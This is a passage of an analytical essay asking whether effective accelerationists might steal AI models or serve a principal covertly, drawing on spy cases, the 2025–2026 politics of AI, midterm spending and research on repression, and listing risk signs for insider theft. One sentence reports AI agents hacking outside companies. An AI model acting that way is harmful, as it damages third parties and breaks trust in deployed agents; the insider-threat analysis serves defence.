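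Self-interest deters people only from crimes that are likely to leave them worse off. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded confidential files before leaving in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. He had also founded a church devoted to a future AI god. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence. Nothing suggests that he took the files for his church, and e/acc did not yet exist. Still, his case shows how an engineer could commit a crime without having to choose between his belief in AI and his hope of getting rich from it.

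### Whether the philosophy is a veneer

In Citation Needed in 2023, Molly White called effective altruism and effective accelerationism a "thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's usual impulses, including greed. She found it suspicious that both philosophies suit people who are becoming very rich, and asked where to find the "once-billionaires" who had adopted one of them and decided that their wealth was indefensible. She read Andreessen's manifesto as the complaint of an investor who missed the days when nobody questioned founders. His firm had hurt its reputation by betting heavily on cryptocurrency, technology workers were organising, and legislators were considering new rules. Maréchal similarly describes a belief in which building superhuman AI quickly is both a moral imperative and the investment of a lifetime.

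If White is right, members will support the cause only as long as it benefits them, and none will go to prison for it. But the lack of billionaires who give away their wealth is better evidence that effective altruists are insincere than that effective accelerationists are, because only effective altruist principles call for giving. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* does not suggest that wealth is indefensible. Sincere and cynical accelerationists would both keep their money, so keeping it does not show whether someone is sincere.

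Cases where the doctrine conflicts with members' financial interests are more revealing, and Verdon's agreement with the Department of Commerce may be one. In 2023 he told Fridman, "I just want separation of AI and state", and warned that if the government and the biggest companies became too close, they could form a cartel with absolute power over the public. In 2026 he agreed in principle to let the government own part of his company, Extropic, and said in its announcement that he was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration".

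Verdon could defend the deal by saying that his warning was about dominant companies and that Extropic is a small challenger. He had also complained in 2023 that AI hardware depended too heavily on Nvidia, on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A new kind of chip from an American factory would reduce that dependence. This defence is reasonable but also convenient, since it permits a deal worth up to $75 million. The deal suggests that Verdon would not give up a large sum for this principle, but it does not show that he is insincere, because most people interpret their principles generously when that much money is at stake.

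White's argument is also mainly about the rich, and followers may sincerely believe what their leaders merely find useful. A 23-year-old engineer could take the line about murder more seriously than Andreessen does. White writes that the philosophy can justify "nearly any course of action an adherent wants to take". She is criticizing wealthy people's excuses, and she mentions Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu, but a follower could also use such a flexible doctrine to excuse theft.

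### Wealthy spies and junior engineers

Money and position have not reliably kept people from making sacrifices for an ideology. Kendall Myers, who spied for Cuba, was a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell, and Donald Maclean, who spied for the Soviet Union, was the son of a cabinet minister. Frederick Vanderbilt Field, a descendant of the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, supported communist causes even though his relatives disinherited him for his politics. In 1951 he went to jail for refusing to tell a court who had put up bail for Communist Party leaders.

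These men chose a cause opposed to the interests of their own class. An effective accelerationist with shares in an AI company has never had to make that choice. The examples therefore show that wealth does not stop a committed person, but they give no reason to think that people whose cause makes them wealthy will become committed.

Manuel Rocha's case is a bigger problem for the argument from self-interest. Rocha served as American ambassador to Bolivia, later prospered in business, and posed as a firm conservative. In 2024 he admitted that he had secretly worked for Cuba for decades, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He did not have to give up a good career to be an agent, because the career made him useful to Cuba. A person who leaves a job in protest loses the income immediately, but a long-term agent keeps it until someone finds out, and one who is confident of never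 being caught might give that loss little weight.

Junior members have less to lose than investors, at least at first. On the same assumptions as before, a young engineer who earns $120,000 a year and would earn $60,000 after prison would have an expected loss of $450,000, less than a quarter of the senior engineer's. That figure is too low if her pay would have risen, and someone in her twenties has more working years to lose. But people that age often have no children, mortgage or senior post to protect. Doug McAdam called this freedom "biographical availability" and thought it made high-risk activism easier. Hector Monsegur lacked it because he was bringing up two children.

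A junior post doesn't always mean limited access, either. Jack Teixeira was 21 when the FBI arrested him for leaking classified documents. The people with the most to lose from a conviction, such as Andreessen, may never handle a model's files. The argument from self-interest is therefore most convincing for well-known members and weaker for unknown employees, who would be more useful to a principal.

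If an investor's financial interests and beliefs always agree, colleagues never see which the investor would put first, and a sincere belief can go unnoticed for years. A ban on advanced AI would reveal such beliefs, because some investors would move their money elsewhere and others might not.

### What exposure cost Beff Jezos

The closest thing to a real test came on 1 December 2023, when *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Verdon had been hiding from the public both that he wrote as Jezos and that he ran a start-up. He told Fridman that he had learned secrecy at Google's research division X, where employees could not discuss their projects even with other Google employees. He began the account towards the end of his time there, partly to escape the pressure of answering for everything he said. He also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or reputation,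 and he compared this to restarting a video game with the skills of someone who had already finished it.

Reporters linked Verdon to Jezos largely by comparing Verdon's voice in recorded talks with Jezos's in live audio discussions on Twitter. Verdon said they had also studied company filings and his private Facebook account. The reporters then contacted his investors, which he found "pretty scary", since investors are the closest thing a founder has to a boss. The investors asked him what he was going to do. He decided to confirm the story and disclose the company because, he said, he had a responsibility to it and the reporters had him "cornered".

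Solana, in *Thot Police*, complained that *Forbes* had published an interview that Verdon gave under "extreme emotional duress", and that the reporter had given little thought to whether the article might get him fired. But Verdon had already left Google, and his investors stayed with him. The day after the article appeared, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name, and two days after that, Extropic announced its $14.1 million in funding. Investors must have agreed to most or all of that money before the article, so the exposure did not attract it. On 8 December he told his side of the story to a friendly panel in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). His following had grown by about a third, and the long conversation with Fridman came later that month.

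Verdon lost the freedom of anonymity. He thought that executives at AI companies had paid attention to what Jezos's followers said about them, and that opponents now knew where to apply pressure to silence him. The loss mattered to him because he thinks that restricting people's speech also restricts their thoughts. His co-founder Bayeslord stayed anonymous, and Verdon hoped that would last "forever".

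However, Verdon was hiding only his name, not covert service. He had no principal and was not concealing a crime. Exposure did him no harm with the people whose respect he wanted, and he became better known and found allies ready to defend him. Anthony Blunt, by contrast, lost much of his standing among the people he had lived with for decades when he was exposed. Verdon's experience suggests that a prominent member can benefit from exposure when the secret is only a name, but it doesn't show what he would do if he stood to lose his company or his liberty.

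### What a lack of known cases would show

Verdon made his clearest sacrifice before he was well known. He told Fridman that he left his job at a big technology company, moved back in with his parents, gave up his apartment, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics chips. The chance of getting rich makes this weaker evidence of conviction, since founders with no such philosophy do much the same in the hope of owning part of a valuable company.

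It is unclear whether any other member has lost a job, broken the law or faced prosecution for the cause. Employers and courts do not routinely record what a person believes about technocapital, and an engineer fired for leaking might have leaked for several reasons.

Even a confirmed absence of cases would show little. Take the earlier illustrative figure of 50 members who are both committed and usefully placed, and suppose generously that there have been that many since the movement began in May 2022. They would have had about 225 person-years in which to act. If each had a 1 in 75 chance of acting in any year, the expected number of cases would be three, and there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of none. Finding no cases could therefore rule out, with reasonable confidence, only rates higher than that. If half of all cases were still undiscovered, the threshold would rise to about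 1 in 38 a year. These are high rates for such a serious act, and a much lower one would still concern an AI company.

Effective accelerationists have had few opportunities to show that they would accept prison for their opinions, because those opinions are legal and popular with powerful people. Andreessen was not arrested for publishing his manifesto. Benjamin Gitlow, by contrast, helped found the first American communist parties in September 1919, and by February 1920 a New York court had convicted him of criminal anarchy for publishing a manifesto. He spent more than two years in prison.

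Secret work took much longer to begin and longer still to become public. Whittaker Chambers, who carried documents for a Soviet spy ring in Washington, joined the Communist Party in 1925, went underground in 1932 and testified about it to Congress in 1948. Effective accelerationism is now about as old as American communism was in early 1924, before Chambers joined.

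## Political allies and the need for secrecy

Effective accelerationists saw a president take up much of their programme within three years of their first newsletter, whereas the American communists never came near to governing the country. This is the best reason to doubt the fifth premise. People with powerful allies seem to need no secret agents, because a friendly official can cancel rules that an agent could not remove by theft.

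History only partly supports the idea that powerful allies make secrecy unnecessary, since this holds only for aims the allies share. Soviet spying in Washington flourished during the wartime alliance. The Soviet government still needed spies to get things no ally would hand over, such as the design of the atomic bomb, and the friendly mood made the spies harder to notice.

### From the 2024 election to the "Hoax Buster"

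According to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Donald Trump had not campaigned on AI, although his allies were preparing "AI Manhattan Projects". His party's platform did promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

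In July 2025 Trump launched an AI Action Plan at an event that Fortune (2025) called a victory lap for the "accelerationists". Their leader in Washington was David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, whom Trump had made his AI and cryptocurrency "czar". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had come from Marc Andreessen's firm, was also there. That November, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of pro-regulation groups to a few donors linked to effective altruism. Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" therefore included one of those donors, Vitalik Buterin, who calls himself an accelerationist of sorts.

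The alliance came under strain in May 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that officials considered reviewing the most powerful models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up.

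In September, several AI industry leaders asked for a slower pace of development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts about a "sick conspiracy" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the *All-In* summit, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

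His officials publicly criticized effective altruism. A Department of War account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the ideology behind AI safety was "pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. Gold described such posts as a pro-AI meme campaign.

### Whose victory it was

People who call themselves effective accelerationists did little to shape the administration's policy. They posted and debated, and Guillaume Verdon praised the policy and accepted the administration's provisional offer of money for his company. Nobody has shown that any of the movement's founders drafted an order or changed an official's mind. Investors did more, though Trump and his officials made the decisions. Andreessen, who put the movement's label in a profile and may count as a member on that basis, sits on the president's science council,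 which Sacks co-chairs.

The evidence of influence is strongest for Sacks, who had direct access to the president, objected to the review plan and then saw Trump weaken it. But this sequence of events doesn't prove that Sacks influenced the decision. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts, and *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives two other reasons for the administration's stance, fear of China and fear of a fall in the stock market. Sacks's argument about China also didn't depend on e/acc's ideas about entropy. The memes don't prove e/acc's influence either, since Trump already liked AI-generated ones.

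Who obtained a policy hardly matters for the fifth premise, since a believer who gets the policy she wanted has no need to steal for it. It matters more that her allies share only her wish for speed. In late September a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "possible machine minds over Americans", and listed civil-rights-like protections for digital minds among the movement's horrors. Verdon's wish for a morality that does not depend on what a mind is made of would fit the same list. A post-humanist who wants machines to inherit the future has no allies in this White House on that point, so the fifth premise may still hold for her.

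Allies in Washington also have limited power to stop AI companies from slowing down or withholding models. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in September, Elon Musk, whom Verdon admires, replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies they could slow down if their models frightened them, but should stop asking for regulation. If a company lawfully shelved a finished model, an accelerationist employee could not expect the president to release it. She could leave for a rival, as Verdon recommends, but she could not lawfully take the model with her. Employees with the best access to models may therefore get the least help from the alliance.

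The alliance is also divided. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reports a split within the administration over AI policy.

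Powerful people may still want secrecy when the public dislikes their cause. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, for example, describes payments by Build American AI, a non-profit tied to a political network that technology investors support. Influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines, and were later encouraged to talk about China. They labelled some posts as adverts but did not always make clear who was paying. This falls well short of covert service, because an influencer who hides a sponsor is unlikely to go to prison.

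### What the super PACs bought

The alliance faced voters on 3 November 2026, and the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent heavily on the election. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts their combined spending at $250 million. About $170 million of it came from cryptocurrency committees. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

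The AI money came mainly from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that by late October only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

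Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Bores was not close to leading his congressional primary when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and that the attack helped his campaign. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future could count the result as a win, it did little for acceleration.

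The table shows the competitive general election races with AI money that White had listed as decided by 4 November. Some of the money went to the candidate's earlier primary.

| Race | AI committee and amount | Candidate it favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million | Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers | Lost |
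| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall | Lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | Laurie Buckhout | Lost |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | Rhett Marques | Lost |
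| Colorado District 8 | Public First, $600,000 | Manny Rutinel | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 (primary) | Pete Ricketts | Won |

White's headline figures make the AI committees look worse than this because they also include the cryptocurrency industry. She found that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent against Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race in Ohio.

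The committees describe the results differently. Fairshake, the largest network of cryptocurrency committees, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a slightly different count, in which Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Both accounts are accurate, but White's better measures the effect of money, because a donation to a certain winner does not change the result. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, though it too had lost its most expensive race. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

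The table is weak evidence of how voters view acceleration. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. Most of the losers in the table were Republicans who might have lost without any AI money. Two of them had already broken with Trump on AI. Collins had asked for a balance between AI's promise and its risks, and Rogers had said "we must slow down development of AI". The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence because voters were deciding directly on AI's physical expansion, and they went against the data centres in 40 of 41.

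### Frightened voters with other priorities

Polls from September explain why candidates were nervous. Hashim and colleagues cite a *Politico* survey in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In other polls they cite, 60 per cent wanted the country to slow AI for safety even if China got ahead, and 80 per cent thought mass unemployment at least somewhat likely. The fear crossed party lines, with 17 per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thinking the destruction of humanity "almost certain".

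Yet AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters called important. People can believe that AI may kill everyone and still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its meme campaign, but a single poll cannot show a rise, and the industry's own warnings in the same weeks could also have caused one.

The polls mean that effective accelerationists' political allies are unreliable. A committee that Trump funded had attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres. In October, Thompson (2026) reported in *Executives Who Sucked Up to Trump Panic as Disaster Looms* that some of the world's richest people were preparing for a Democratic victory. They were adjusting to a change of power, as rich people usually can, which is very different from operating in secret.

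### If the lawful route closed

If accelerationists work openly because they are succeeding politically, a defeat might push some of them into secrecy. The clearest example of such a defeat would be the passage of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

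The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Trump could veto it until January 2029, and an override would take two-thirds of both houses. His administration is moving in the opposite direction, even in the words it uses for AI. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the department extended Trump's preferred term to emails, speeches and official titles. American diplomats now use almost the same word for AI in general that Sanders uses for what he wants to ban.

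Suppose a ban passed anyway. Let *o* be the chance that a believer's cause succeeds if she keeps to the law, and *s* the chance if she also commits a crime for it. The crime adds *s* − *o*. A ban would lower *o*, but it would usually lower *s* too, because a stolen model is worth less in a country where nobody may run it. If *s* fell from 91 to 25 per cent and *o* from 90 to 20, the crime would add five percentage points instead of one and would be more tempting. If *s* fell to 20.5 per cent instead, the crime would add only half a point and would be less tempting than before the ban. Defeat therefore strengthens the motive only where a secret crime would add more to the cause's chances than it would have before.

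A divided government is a serious exception to the claim that the powerful have no need of secret agents. In 1984 Congress prohibited military aid to the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Oliver North and others on President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly kept the aid flowing, partly with profits from arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted North of three felonies in 1989, though an appeals court overturned the convictions. North's allies were among the most powerful people in the country, and they made the secret work possible. If a future Congress restricted AI under a president who opposed the restriction, officials could be tempted to evade it in the same way, and a believer in effective accelerationism who helped them would be working for people she could respect. There is no sign that anyone plans this.

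### What repression does to movements

Political scientists have studied for decades whether repression frightens movements into giving up or makes them more extreme. In a 2007 review of the field, Christian Davenport found that repression reduced dissent in some studies, increased it in others, and had no effect in still others.

Some of the disagreement arises because studies examine different kinds of repression. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. They found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence, and only one measure, a huge military operation in 1972, was followed by fewer attacks. Using Guatemalan police archives, Christopher Sullivan (2016) found that repressing open protest tended to increase later dissent, while repressing secret organising tended to reduce it.

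Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl (1990) studied a case closer to this one, West German opponents of nuclear power, who were also fighting over a technology. They found that repression deterred people directly but could also increase protest indirectly. Activists who thought the repression illegitimate, and had friends who agreed, encouraged one another to do more. A scattered online movement has fewer such friendships than a local protest group, so repression is more likely to disperse it.

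After the government's mass arrests of radicals in the winter of 1919–20, the two new American communist parties lost most of their members, and those who stayed went underground. They spent much of their time there quarrelling under false names, and within two years they had set up a legal party again. Secrecy hindered the movement, and the important Soviet spy rings came later, when the party was legal and growing.

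Most of this research concerns violence, street protest or mass-membership parties. The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw a product but not advocacy for it. A believer could still post, publish, campaign and vote, so she might resent the ban without concluding that she had no lawful options left.

### What else a believer could do

Scientists and programmers have faced prohibitions before, and many found alternatives to working in secret. Roger Pedersen, a stem cell researcher in California, moved to Cambridge, England, in 2001 when it looked as if American policy would hold back his field. Effective accelerationists are well placed to do the same, since many have skills that other countries would welcome, and Verdon has already changed countries once over politics. However, an engineer who moved could not take a data centre with her, and taking her employer's model would be theft.

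Others have challenged government restrictions in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption method, sued the American government over its export rules in 1995 instead of defying them, and judges agreed that computer code could count as protected speech. Cody Wilson, an anarchist who published designs for a 3D-printed gun in 2013, removed them when the State Department told him to and sued two years later. Wilson was at least as radical and provocative as most effective accelerationists. A movement with billionaire supporters could afford very good lawyers to bring similar cases.

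Open defiance requires more courage. A believer could publish a banned model under her own name and dare the government to prosecute. By risking prison, she would show the willingness to suffer that covert service requires, but a principal could no longer use her once everyone knew who she was.

The easiest course for accelerationists is to wait, since Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the midterms and the next presidential election is in 2028. The ones to worry about are those who think that superhuman AI is two years away and that China will build it first, because they would find it hardest to wait.

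Secret work remains possible even when there are alternatives. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos, from which twin girls had been born. He had kept the project largely secret, but he wanted credit and had prepared publicity videos, so he meant the secrecy to last only until he announced the results. He went to prison for three years. An accelerationist who broke a ban would probably want the same recognition, which makes a single secret act more likely than sustained covert service.

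### Signs of a changing risk

Nobody has tested the following signs on effective accelerationists. They follow from the earlier cases and from the research on repression.

| Observable change | Likely effect on the risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A broad criminal ban on advanced AI passes and survives in court | Raises it | Believers lose both their work and their best legal remedy |
| A government orders a company to destroy a working model | Raises it sharply for a short time | A single act could still save the model, and there is a deadline |
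| Well-known members celebrate a leaker or pay for the defence | Raises it | Sacrifice begins to earn respect, as it did among Jeremy Hammond's supporters |
| Members talk less about why acceleration is right and more about how to evade a rule | Raises it | Practical talk was more common among extremists later convicted of crimes |
| Congress and the president fight openly over AI controls | Raises it slightly | Officials themselves could become principals |
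| Lawmakers choose a narrow ban and license other work | Lowers it | Most believers can keep their careers |
| Well-known members condemn theft and fund lawsuits | Lowers it | The movement offers an honourable open alternative |
| Other countries legally hire the people a ban displaces | Lowers it | Leaving becomes easier than hiding |

If effective accelerationists stopped posting after a ban, most would probably have lost interest, but a few might be hiding. An outsider could not tell the two groups apart by their silence alone.

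Governments and companies could also create the risk by looking for it clumsily. An employer that questioned engineers about their opinions would give lawful believers a grievance and a reason to hide their views, and Opp and Roehl's results suggest that friends who shared the grievance would harden one another. Controls on who can copy an unreleased model apply equally to believers, people in debt and people who want to show off. They would also be more likely than questions about opinions to stop someone like Jack Teixeira, because he had no cause to reveal.
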